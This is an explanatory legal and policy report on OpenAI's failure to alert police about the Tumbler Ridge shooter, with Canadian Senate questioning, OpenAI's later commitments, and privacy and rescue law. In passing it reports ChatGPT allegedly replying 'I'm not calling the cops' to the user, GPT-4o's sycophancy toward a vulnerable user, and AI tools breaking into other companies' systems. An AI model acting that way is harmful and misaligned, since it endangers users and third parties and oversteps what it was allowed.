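# Holding AI companies accountable for withholding safety information: the legal options and their limits

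## What safety information do AI companies hold, and what happened when OpenAI did not share it?

AI companies hold safety-relevant information, which is what they know about dangerous users, hazards in their products, and accidents or risks involving their models. A company with a chatbot has access to what its users write, and its monitoring software flags some of those who write about killing people. Its tests and the complaints it receives may show that a product harms some users. Its engineers will often be the first to know when one of its models causes an accident, for instance by breaking into another firm's computers. People outside the company can seldom find out these things for themselves, so much depends on whether the company tells anyone, and on what the law can do when it doesn't and someone is harmed.

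Much of the present debate stems from a case in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, closed the account of a user there who had been writing about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Canadian senators have since questioned the government about the case, and survivors, bereaved families and the province have sued OpenAI.

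In this report, a referral is a company's report to the police about a user. A referral threshold is the level of danger at which a company makes, or must make, a referral. In June 2025, OpenAI applied a threshold it had written itself.

### The decision of June 2025

*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) explains that OpenAI's software scans conversations in real time. The company can restrict or ban an account that breaks its rules, and in serious cases the software passes the account to human reviewers. If they find a credible threat, OpenAI may give account data to the police.

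On 26 February 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, about how the company had handled Van Rootselaar's account. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the account warranted a referral. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

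The threshold for referral, as quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." Someone can pose such a risk without having a plan, or have a plan without typing it into a chatbot. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user might never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack and still pose a risk of imminent violence. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered it today, which is not an admission that the company broke its own rule at the time. But since OpenAI already held enough information in June 2025 to justify a referral by its present standard, a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation for its silence.

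O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among the staff. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees debated whether to contact Canadian police and that the company did not do so, according to TechCrunch's summary in *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended calling the police, but company leaders decided against it. The Next Web presents this as settled fact, although the account of the internal debate originated with the *Journal*.

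The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge. They say the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). That team handles public relations and political relationships, and its head is Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One amended complaint alleges that the company rejected the recommendation twice and that worry about its reputation and valuation influenced the decision (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

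OpenAI disputes much of this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In its motion to dismiss the suits, OpenAI also denied that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved and that the company was protecting its valuation or public image. The court will hear the motion on 11 February 2027, EconoTimes reports. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling will not settle who decided what.

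The two sides may disagree less on the central point than it seems. The investigators allegedly found that the threat was credible. OpenAI's threshold also required it to be imminent, so a manager could have accepted the finding and still concluded that the case did not meet the threshold. If that is what happened, the dispute is about whether imminence was a sensible requirement and who should have applied it.

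Some of the conversations are now public because a federal judge refused in December 2026 to keep most of them sealed. In a spring 2025 message quoted in the complaints, Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack" (Johnson, 2026, *‘Barbie with a body count’*). ChatGPT replied that such thoughts were more common than people realise. She answered that she enjoyed them and wrote, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." In other exchanges she mentioned having access to firearms and discussed a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, a shopping centre in Alberta.

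OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted selectively. It counts more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT, more than 500 messages urging her to seek professional help, and more than 10,000 messages with no reference to the school or any plaintiff. These totals are evidence of how the chatbot behaved, but they are weaker evidence about the June 2025 decision, for which what matters is the material the reviewers had in front of them. The same caution applies to the plaintiffs' quotations. One exchange Johnson describes, about whether people would idolise a female shooter, took place six months before the attack, after OpenAI had closed the account its reviewers examined. The spring messages came before the flag, so whether the reviewers read them matters a good deal.

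### From the ban to the apology

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after her name had become public. It then gave the account to the police, according to O'Leary.

On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and then herself. It was the deadliest school shooting in Canada since 1989.

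Accounts agree that eight victims died; a total of nine includes the shooter. Counts of the injured differ. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) put the number at about 25 in the first weeks, and Michigan Public (2026) later reported around two dozen. The Next Web gives 27, which matches the number of people treated for any injury. Only two survivors had gunshot wounds.

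After the attack, OpenAI contacted the RCMP with information about the shooter and her use of ChatGPT. The public learned of the banned account from the press about ten days after the shooting. Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, where they met him and other ministers on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in early March Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it. He had reason to ask, because OpenAI had already been refining its criteria with outside experts and that work had not led it back to the account it closed in June. According to O'Leary, the work had begun "several months" before her letter, and so before the shooting.

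Altman apologised in an open letter to the town, dated 23 April and released the next day. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web noted that Altman did not say in the letter that any employee had recommended a referral. He also made no specific commitment about future policy.

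Local police also had reason to worry about Van Rootselaar. TechCrunch reported that they had gone to her home after she started a fire while under the influence of drugs. Officers had also seized guns from the home on an earlier visit, and returned them when their lawful owner applied to have them back. Nobody can say with confidence what the RCMP would have done with a referral from OpenAI in June 2025. That uncertainty does not excuse OpenAI for not alerting police, but it makes it harder to prove that doing so would have saved lives.

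### Dangerous users, product hazards and model incidents

The Tumbler Ridge case is an example of a company withholding information about a dangerous user. Such information concerns one person and usually comes from conversations that person believed were private. The police or whoever is under threat could act on it. Sharing it does some harm even when the company is right, and more when the company is wrong and sends police to the home of someone who was writing fiction.

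A company can normally disclose information about a hazard in its product without naming anyone, because the information concerns the product's effect on users in general. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a suit brought by a ChatGPT user, alleges that Lines's mental state deteriorated while GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, kept him hooked, and that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous. It quotes OpenAI's later statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." This shows that OpenAI recognised the fault at some point. But a concealment claim depends on when OpenAI knew, and the later statement does not by itself show that it knew while Lines was coming to harm.

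A developer may also hold information about an incident or risk in its own models. Techdirt's *negligence* page describes two such incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's AI tools hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Soon afterwards Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its models had breached three companies during security tests. Anthropic disclosed its own case, so it is an example of this type of information but not of withholding it. An outsider who notices a break-in may be unable to tell that an AI model was responsible, let alone that the same model could do it again elsewhere. The natural recipients of this information are the affected companies and a public authority that can compare incidents across developers.

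One set of events can involve more than one type of information. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain that OpenAI did not tell the police about the shooter, and also about what ChatGPT wrote to her. In one exchange quoted in the complaints, she asked what would stop her from attacking the mall, and ChatGPT's reply included the words "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." That exchange raises a question about a product hazard, which is whether OpenAI should have known that its chatbot could produce such replies and told the public. The legal rules for that question differ from the rules for whether OpenAI should have reported a dangerous user.

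### Staying silent and never having looked

OpenAI knew about the first of Van Rootselaar's two accounts before the shooting. Its software flagged the account, employees read it, and the company decided not to pass on a warning. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. If so, any fault there was in its detection methods rather than in a decision to withhold a warning.

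OpenAI also relies on lack of knowledge in a woman's lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

However, a company partly controls whether it is withholding information or simply doesn't have it, because it decides how sensitive its detection software is. If the software is set to let most violent conversations through, employees see few of them, and the company can later truthfully say that nobody knew. It is harder to say whether the company knew about a conversation that the software flagged but no employee opened. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, which help determine how much the company knows.

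Product testing raises the same difficulty. Lines's lawyers say OpenAI knew GPT-4o was dangerous, but they also say it squeezed months of safety testing into one week. If the second allegation is true, it suggests that OpenAI avoided finding out whether the model was dangerous.

A law that penalises companies only for withholding what they actually knew would give them a reason to investigate less, which is why some legal rules also cover what a company should have known. A failure-to-warn claim, for example, is a product liability claim alleging that the maker did not disclose a danger it knew or should have known about. That standard seems right for product hazards, since it pushes the maker to test. It is more troubling for dangerous users, because a company can only learn what its users are planning by reading what they write, and a legal duty to know would come close to a duty to monitor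 everyone.

### Civil, criminal and regulatory liability

A company that withholds safety-relevant information may face three types of legal proceeding. The details vary between Canada, the United States and the European Union, but the main differences are these:

| | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability | The injured person or the family, and sometimes a government that has suffered losses | That the company breached a legal obligation and so caused the harm; it is enough that this is more likely than not | Compensation, and sometimes a court order |
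| Criminal liability | A public prosecutor | Every element of a defined offence, usually including intent or some other guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | A conviction, with a fine for a company or prison for an individual |
| Regulatory liability | A regulator or another public official | Breach of a specific rule; often there is no need to show that anyone came to harm | A fine, or an order to change a practice or a product |

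By September 2026, victims and families had filed 37 civil claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026). The hard part for these plaintiffs is proving that OpenAI had a legal obligation, since the company argues that it had no duty to warn the police.

Criminal law requires more than a failure to report. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a man from Washington state with conspiracy to murder in connection with the Tumbler Ridge attack. They allege that he not only knew of Van Rootselaar's plans and told no one, but also gave her advice and money and agreed to broadcast the shooting. No prosecutor has charged OpenAI over the attack. Florida has opened a criminal investigation of the company over the Florida State University shooting, but on the suspicion that ChatGPT advised the gunman,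 which also goes beyond a failure to report him.

A regulatory case can begin before anyone gets hurt. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes the accusation, which could expose it to millions of dollars in fines (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under that law, so if the attorney general decides not to, the accusation has no legal effect.

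## What did Canadian senators ask, and what came of the government's reviews?

On 25 February 2026, the day after OpenAI's executives met ministers in Ottawa, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology opened a study of artificial intelligence. The Senate is the appointed upper house of Canada's Parliament. The committee's first witness was Mark Schaan, associate deputy minister at the federal industry department. Two senators asked him what the law could do about a company in OpenAI's position. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) is the official transcript of the hearing.

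### The committee hearing of 25 February

Schaan had already told the committee that Canada has no general AI statute. But he objected to the common description of AI as unregulated, because privacy law and the rules of the financial, transport and health regulators apply to it.

Senator Marilou McPhedran mentioned the American lawsuits over chatbots' alleged harm to young people, and OpenAI's failure to warn officials about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. She then asked which legally binding instruments protect Canadians now and which ones they need.

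Schaan began with the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for private companies, which requires consent for the use of personal information. He then described the gaps the government wanted to fill: people should be able to find out that they are dealing with an automated system, learn what personal information went into a decision about them, and control digital likenesses of themselves. These aims are reasonable, but they have little to do with a company that reads a user's violent messages and doesn't report them.

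At the end of his answer, he came closer to McPhedran's point, saying that Canada already had some tools, including the Criminal Code and several "duty-of-care obligations" to tell others about imminent harm. He did not name a statute or court decision that creates such an obligation, and it is far from obvious that one applied to OpenAI. He also accepted that gaps remained.

Senator Margo Greenwood of British Columbia asked what legal framework could prevent another such tragedy, and what the government was doing to "hold companies accountable if they withhold information such as this".

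Schaan replied that his department was reviewing its "tool kit" with the justice, heritage and public safety departments. He said privacy law had a role when people hand over their personal information, the Criminal Code might help address the risk of harm and the imminent threat of violence, and forthcoming online harms legislation could deal with content. He added that the government had met OpenAI to stress the importance of involving the police "when there is a credible threat of harm".

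In June 2025, OpenAI's referral threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. If ministers wanted the company to refer every credible threat, they were asking for a much lower threshold. But Schaan also spoke of imminent harm and imminent violence, so it is unclear which standard the government had in mind. He was speaking off the cuff and probably did not intend to distinguish credible threats from imminent ones, but anyone drafting a reporting duty would have to.

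Schaan's answer was also mostly about prevention, though Greenwood had asked about accountability, which implies some consequence for a company that stays silent. Schaan listed areas of law where the government might put a rule, but he did not mention a penalty, a regulator to impose it, or a date.

Greenwood tried again, asking Schaan what accountability measures the government would apply to companies and what legal frameworks would support them. She then added a question about Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that First Nations, Inuit and Métis peoples should control data about themselves. Schaan answered only the question about data sovereignty. The government's chief information officer, Dominic Rochon, then spoke about consulting Indigenous peoples on the privacy and access laws that bind the government itself, and another senator took the floor.

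Schaan may not have been evading the accountability question. Each senator had four minutes for both questions and answers, and a witness asked two questions at once will often answer the one he can. Schaan was also a civil servant, and could hardly announce a policy that ministers had not yet chosen. But he did not answer the question, and senators returned to it in the following weeks.

### Questions to the government in March and April

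On 11 March Senator Katherine Hay, a former head of the youth helpline Kids Help Phone, raised the case with Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate. According to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026), the presiding officer cut her off before she reached her question, so Moreau guessed she wanted to know what the government would do. He said four ministers had met OpenAI and demanded, among other things, a direct point of contact with the RCMP and protocols for sending people in distress to local support services.

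Just before the interruption, Hay said that OpenAI had agreed, after sustained pressure, to "raise referral thresholds". She presumably meant that it would refer more accounts, although a higher threshold usually means fewer referrals. O'Leary's letter described a change toward more referrals.

Hay then asked for a timeline for a national approach. Moreau said he could not speculate about one and suggested that she ask Solomon, who would visit the Senate in April. He added that the minister was considering all options, including new legislation.

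On 14 April, Solomon appeared before a Committee of the Whole, a sitting in which all senators may question a minister (official record: Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Senator Chantal Petitclerc reminded him that he had warned OpenAI to "protect our children or the hammer comes down". She said that AI platforms in Canada had no binding obligations to protect children comparable to those in the European Union's AI Act, and asked what concrete measures the government was taking "right now".

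Solomon pointed to a bill from Sean Fraser, the justice minister, that would make it a crime to share sexualised images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the people shown. He said that he would introduce a privacy bill and that Marc Miller, the culture minister, would be more or less responsible for online harms. He had also told the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine OpenAI's systems and report to him, so that the government could decide what type of regulation to adopt. Of the legislation he described, only Fraser's bill was already before Parliament, and it did not address companies withholding safety information.

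Senator David Arnot asked whether AI governance in Canada would rest on "clear, uniform and enforceable legal standards" or would let some sectors go on defining their own. His main concern was the use of personal data in automated decisions, but he began with Tumbler Ridge. His question applies to that case too, because OpenAI applied a threshold it had written itself.

Solomon gave the firmest reply that any senator received, saying "no, we will not rely simply on self-regulation". He said he had been disappointed when OpenAI's executives told him that the company had its own safety protocols, but he did not say what binding rule would replace them. He said the government needed "good information to make good law" and that he would respond once he had the safety institute's assessment. Later in the session he mentioned a voluntary code of conduct on AI with 48 signatories, including IBM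 and Telus, and acknowledged that it was not binding.

It is reasonable to want evidence before legislating, especially when the government knew so little about how AI companies decide whom to report. But waiting for it made the promise to Arnot depend on a review with no public deadline and on information that OpenAI had to supply.

### What OpenAI agreed to change

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary committed OpenAI to continuing to strengthen its referral criteria, setting up direct points of contact with Canadian police, guiding distressed users to local help, and getting better at detecting banned users who return. Global News reported that Solomon welcomed the commitments but said they came without "a detailed plan" for carrying them out. He met Altman on 4 March to ask for more.

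Solomon gave the fullest account of what he obtained in a statement that day, which Ernst quoted at length in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*. Solomon said that Altman had agreed to the RCMP contact and the local support services, and had confirmed that the review of previously flagged cases was under way. According to the statement, OpenAI would also give the government a full report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly break its rules. It would "assess how they would include" Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in reviewing high-risk cases involving Canadian users.

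A promise to assess how to include experts is weaker than a promise to include them. In April, Solomon told senators he had demanded that OpenAI "make sure" it had Canadian mental health and legal experts when it escalated a case. He may have obtained a stronger commitment by then, or been summarising loosely.

Solomon told the Senate that OpenAI's system had reported to the FBI, and that he had therefore insisted on direct reports to local law enforcement. If he described the system correctly, a referral in June 2025 might have gone to the United States first, and someone there would have had to pass it on before any officer in British Columbia could act. This makes the RCMP contact more important than it first appears, and it is another reason to be careful about claims that a referral would have prevented the shooting.

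The more flexible referral criteria have the widest effect because they apply to every account that reaches a reviewer. According to O'Leary, mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. But she still described the test as "imminent and credible risk", and her letter does not include the criteria. She committed OpenAI to keep analysing how it assesses such a risk and to work on transparency about its reports to police, but she gave no date for either.

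These are all promises to a minister, and neither O'Leary's letter nor Solomon's statement mentions a penalty for breaking them. Solomon also cited no law that would stop OpenAI from tightening its criteria again once attention fades. The company has a strong commercial and legal interest in not repeating June 2025, which may be enough for now. Other developers made no such promises in the exchange. Solomon told senators that he had met Anthropic's leaders on the morning of 14 April and discussed how they escalate dangerous cases, but he gave no details.

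The review of past cases could be the most informative of the undertakings. If OpenAI found many accounts that it should have referred under its new criteria, the old threshold was badly set, and the Tumbler Ridge account was one failure among many. If it found very few, the June 2025 decision looks more like an isolated misjudgement. Publishing just the number of accounts, without personal details, would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have done so. Solomon listed the review among his demands on 14 April, almost six weeks after Altman had confirmed it was under way, but said nothing about its results.

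### The safety institute's assessment

In November 2024, the government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, with $50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that predates the shooting, describes the institute's work as research, joint testing of models with institutes abroad, and guidance for government and the public. It does not mention any power to inspect or penalise companies. The institute seems to have gained access to OpenAI because Solomon demanded it and OpenAI agreed.

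Its usual subjects include deepfake detection and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Judging how a company decides whether to call the police is rather different work and requires knowledge of threat assessment and policing as well as machine learning.

What the institute was assessing also changed. On 4 March, Solomon said he would ask it to examine OpenAI's "model" and give his office technical advice. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that on 10 April he said the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report. He promised, "We will get accountability."

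Tests of the model could show what ChatGPT writes to someone who talks about killing people. To learn why OpenAI did not tell the police, the institute would need to study the company's procedures, and preferably the records of how staff applied them to Van Rootselaar's account. The procedures alone would show only what reviewers were supposed to do, and the dispute over June 2025 is partly about whether managers overruled the reviewers. Solomon did not say whether the institute had seen the records.

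On 14 April Solomon was still waiting for the assessment, and there is no public sign that the Canadian AI Safety Institute has finished it. The institute has published other work since, including a post on 8 July about what information AI evaluators should share.

The institute may have delivered its report privately. Solomon never promised to publish it; he told senators that the institute would "report back to me". There are good reasons to keep part of it confidential, since a detailed account of how OpenAI detects dangerous users would help those users avoid detection. But that does not justify withholding everything, because without at least a summary of the findings, senators cannot tell whether OpenAI's new procedures work or whether the evidence supports whatever regulation Solomon eventually chooses.

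### Privacy law, online harms and the Criminal Code

Solomon himself controlled the privacy reform part of the legislative plan, but on 14 April he was still only promising a bill. He told senators that it would update a 26-year-old law and protect children's information. He was also looking closely at transparency for automated decisions, such as those about mortgages or job interviews, and at a right to have personal information deleted.

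Privacy law affects referrals because it determines when a company may give the police information about a user without the user's consent. But neither Schaan nor Solomon told senators that the government planned to change that part of the law. A right to deletion might even hinder referrals, because a company cannot pass on messages it has erased. The bill would therefore need an exception for conversations that the company's reviewers were still examining. That drafting problem can be solved, but it illustrates why a stronger privacy law is not in itself an answer to Greenwood.

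On the Criminal Code, Schaan's remark about the imminent threat of violence was the closest either man came to suggesting a new rule for cases like Tumbler Ridge. Fraser was no more specific after the February meeting with OpenAI. He said the government wanted to do more to protect Canadians, and Solomon said all options for regulating chatbots were on the table, according to Bronskill (2026), in *Ministers raise prospect of new AI safety regulations as shooting questions mount*. In April, the only criminal legislation Solomon mentioned to Petitclerc was the bill on sexualised images. He did not propose making it an offence to fail to report a dangerous user.

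The plans for online harms legislation were also vague in April. Karadeglija noted that when Solomon spoke about the promised bill on 10 April, he did not directly say whether it would cover AI chatbots. Four days later, Solomon told the Senate that the online harms work would look at "things like online bans". Bill C-34 is the federal proposal that bears on the reporting of dangerous users.

### The coroner's inquest and the Senate study

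On 3 March British Columbia's chief coroner, Dr Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest, a public hearing into the deaths. He said it would consider how the killer obtained guns and how services identify and support people in crisis. The Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that it would also look at how online platforms and AI services share information with the police. That covers OpenAI's silence more directly than anything Solomon had announced. However, a coroner's jury in British Columbia can only recommend changes and cannot find anyone legally responsible.

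The inquest also has to wait for the police. In Tumbler RidgeLines' *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce*, Baidwan said his office would complete its own investigation after the RCMP finished theirs. He promised the town's mayor that the case would not join the long list of inquests waiting for a date. Hearings usually last two weeks or less, but he expected this one to take longer. In May the province's public safety minister said the police investigation was in its final stages. But on 7 July, five months after the shooting, the RCMP still called it "active and ongoing", according to Hitchins (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*.

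The Conservative Party of BC, an opposition party in the province, welcomed the inquest but continued to call for a full public inquiry. Baidwan doubted that his inquest would leave anything for an inquiry to find, though he said the decision belonged to the premier's office. The premier does not appear to have called one. An inquiry could go further than the inquest because its commissioners may make findings of misconduct. Both could have trouble compelling evidence from OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, who know best why the company did not make the referral.

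The Senate committee's own study was under way by mid-April, when Senator Sharon Burey told Solomon about evidence the committee had heard on AI literacy and public trust in AI. The study covers data governance, ethics, privacy, safety and the social effects of AI, so withheld information is likely to be a small part of whatever the committee reports. The committee's recommendations would not bind the government.

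The senators' questions had produced these results by the latest dates for which there is public information:

| Question | Answer given | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| McPhedran, 25 February: which binding instruments protect Canadians, and which do they need? | Schaan cited privacy law, the Criminal Code and unspecified duties to inform about imminent harm. He accepted that gaps remained. | Solomon had promised a privacy bill but not introduced it by 14 April. |
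| Greenwood, 25 February: how will the government hold companies accountable if they withhold such information? | Schaan said departments were reviewing privacy law, online harms legislation and the Criminal Code. | OpenAI loosened its referral criteria and made further promises to Solomon, with no stated penalty for breaking them. Bill C-34 bears on the reporting of dangerous users. |
| Greenwood's follow-up: which specific accountability measures, and which laws behind them? | None. Schaan answered her other question, on Indigenous data sovereignty. | Solomon said on 10 April that "we will get accountability", but did not specify a measure. |
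| Hay, 11 March: what is the timeline for a national approach? | Moreau would not speculate, and referred her to Solomon. | Solomon gave Petitclerc and Arnot no dates for the privacy or online harms bills when he appeared on 14 April. |
| Petitclerc, 14 April: what is the government doing right now to reduce harm to children? | Solomon cited the bill on sexualised images, future privacy and online harms legislation, and the safety institute's work. | The bill on sexualised images was before Parliament in April. There is no public sign of a finished assessment of OpenAI. |
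| Arnot, 14 April: will enforceable legal standards replace self-defined ones? | Solomon said the government would not rely simply on self-regulation, and would respond after the assessment. | He has not published the assessment or, apparently, the results of OpenAI's review of past cases. |

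## Did any law already require OpenAI to tell the police?

Canadian law does not seem to have required OpenAI to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025, and American law did not require it either. Mark Schaan told senators that Canada already had "duty-of-care obligations" to inform others about imminent harm, but each obligation of this kind covers only particular people or a particular danger. According to the Senate of Canada transcript, he also said that Canadians expect online platforms to have "robust safety protocols and escalation practices". They probably do, but a company does not break the law by failing to meet that expectation.

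Much of the confusion comes from mistaking permission to disclose information for a duty to disclose it. Privacy laws typically forbid companies to share personal information without consent, with listed exceptions. A disclosure that fits an exception is a permitted disclosure, which the company may make but does not have to. Under a reporting duty, a statute requires someone to give an authority specified information and penalises them for failing to do so.

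How these laws apply depends on what OpenAI knew in June 2025. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company banned the user for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities". The two sides dispute how serious the threat looked, but no public evidence shows that the reviewers had found a date or an intended victim.

| Law | Does it forbid, permit or require disclosure? | Effect in June 2025 |
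|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (Canada) | Forbids it without consent, but permits it in listed cases | Probably permitted a referral |
| Common law on rescue (most of Canada and the US) | Does not generally require it | No general obligation to act |
| Quebec's Charter | Requires aid to a person whose life is in peril | Almost certainly did not apply |
| British Columbia's child protection law | Requires a report to child welfare officials | The user was young enough, but OpenAI probably lacked the necessary grounds |
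| Canada's law on reporting online child sexual abuse material | Requires notice to police | Did not cover threats of violence |
| Stored Communications Act (US) | Forbids disclosure of messages, but permits it in emergencies | Permitted a report to US authorities if OpenAI believed there was an emergency; may not cover chatbots |
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A (US) | Requires reports of child sexual exploitation | Did not cover threats of violence |

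### Canada's privacy law

Section 7(3) of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, lists the only cases in which a company "may disclose" personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. Canada's privacy regulators consider OpenAI subject to PIPEDA. In a joint report published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, the federal, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners assessed the company's compliance with PIPEDA and its provincial equivalents.

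Paragraph (d) lets a company approach a government institution, such as the RCMP, on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed". Thinking about violence is not a crime, and it is unclear whether a message that only a chatbot receives counts as a criminal threat under Canadian law. A planned shooting would be a crime, though OpenAI could say that nothing it had read showed one was about to happen. But the company had itself concluded that the user was furthering "violent activities". That phrase may only name a broad category in its usage policy, but a company that bans someone on that basis will struggle to argue that it had no grounds to approach the police.

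Paragraph (e) lets a company give information to a person who needs it because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". If the person the information is about is alive, the company must also tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay. This makes sense when a hospital needs a patient's records, but it is awkward when the subject may be planning a shooting, since the notice would reveal that the company had gone to the police. Paragraph (d) has no such condition, so it is the better basis for most referrals.

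PIPEDA does not define "emergency". The examples in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's guide to privacy in emergencies are events such as floods, pandemics and terrorism, which give little guidance on how to treat one user's messages. Quebec's private-sector privacy law is more specific. It permits disclosure to prevent an act of violence when there is a serious risk of death or serious injury and the threat creates a sense of urgency. British Columbia's law permits disclosure in compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety, with notice to the person concerned.

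OpenAI could probably have lawfully referred the matter to the police in June 2025, especially if its investigators did find a credible threat, but PIPEDA did not require it to. Paragraph (i) permits disclosures "required by law", so PIPEDA would not conflict with a reporting duty in another law, but the paragraph does not create such a duty itself.

The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, seems to read the law the same way. When he presented the joint findings in May 2026, he said the Tumbler Ridge case raised "a separate issue" of what duty organisations should have to disclose risks, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. He probably wouldn't have raised what the duty should be if PIPEDA already contained one. He had earlier told Global News that protection from imminent harm must come with "appropriate thresholds".

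### The duty to rescue

Outside Quebec, Canadian private law comes from the common law, the rules that judges have built up through their decisions. The common law imposes no general duty to rescue. A passer-by who sees a stranger drowning and walks on has done nothing unlawful, even if throwing a rope would have been easy. The Supreme Court of Canada applied similar reasoning in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), holding that the hosts of a party were not liable to a woman whom a drunken guest injured while driving home. American courts also start from the rule that there is no general duty to rescue.

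Defenders of the rule usually argue that the law should stop people from harming each other but not force them to rescue each other. That argument is weaker for a company that monitors its users and employs people to assess threats than for a passer-by. The common law recognises exceptions, mainly where the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on such exceptions in their negligence claims. These exceptions fall short of the settled obligation that Schaan's answer implied, because a court would decide whether one applied only after a shooting.

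The Criminal Code, which Schaan also mentioned, makes it an offence to know that someone is about to commit treason and not tell the authorities, but it has no equivalent for murder. Prosecutors can charge someone with criminal negligence for failing to act only if that person already had a legal duty to act. Provincial laws create a few duties to report. British Columbia, for example, requires hospitals to tell police when they treat gunshot wounds. Schaan may have had rules like these in mind, but no legislature had written one for chatbot companies.

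Quebec is the exception because section 2 of its Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, a provincial statute from 1975, requires every person to help anyone whose life is in peril, either personally or by calling for aid. The duty does not apply if helping would endanger the rescuer or someone else, or if the rescuer has another valid reason not to act.

The Charter would not have applied in Tumbler Ridge, because it governs matters within Quebec's authority and the user and her victims were in British Columbia. Even if she had lived in Montreal, the Charter calls for "necessary and immediate physical assistance", which suggests a person already in danger, such as a struggling swimmer or someone bleeding in the street. In June 2025 OpenAI knew of a user who might become dangerous to people it could not identify. A Quebec court might be more willing to find a duty to act if a user wrote that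 she was standing outside a school with a gun. The company could then call for aid with almost no effort, and its best remaining argument might be that it had no reason to believe her.

### Reports about children

British Columbia's Child, Family and Community Service Act comes closer to covering OpenAI. Anyone with reason to believe that a child needs protection must promptly report it to a child welfare official, even if the information is confidential. Failing to report is an offence punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

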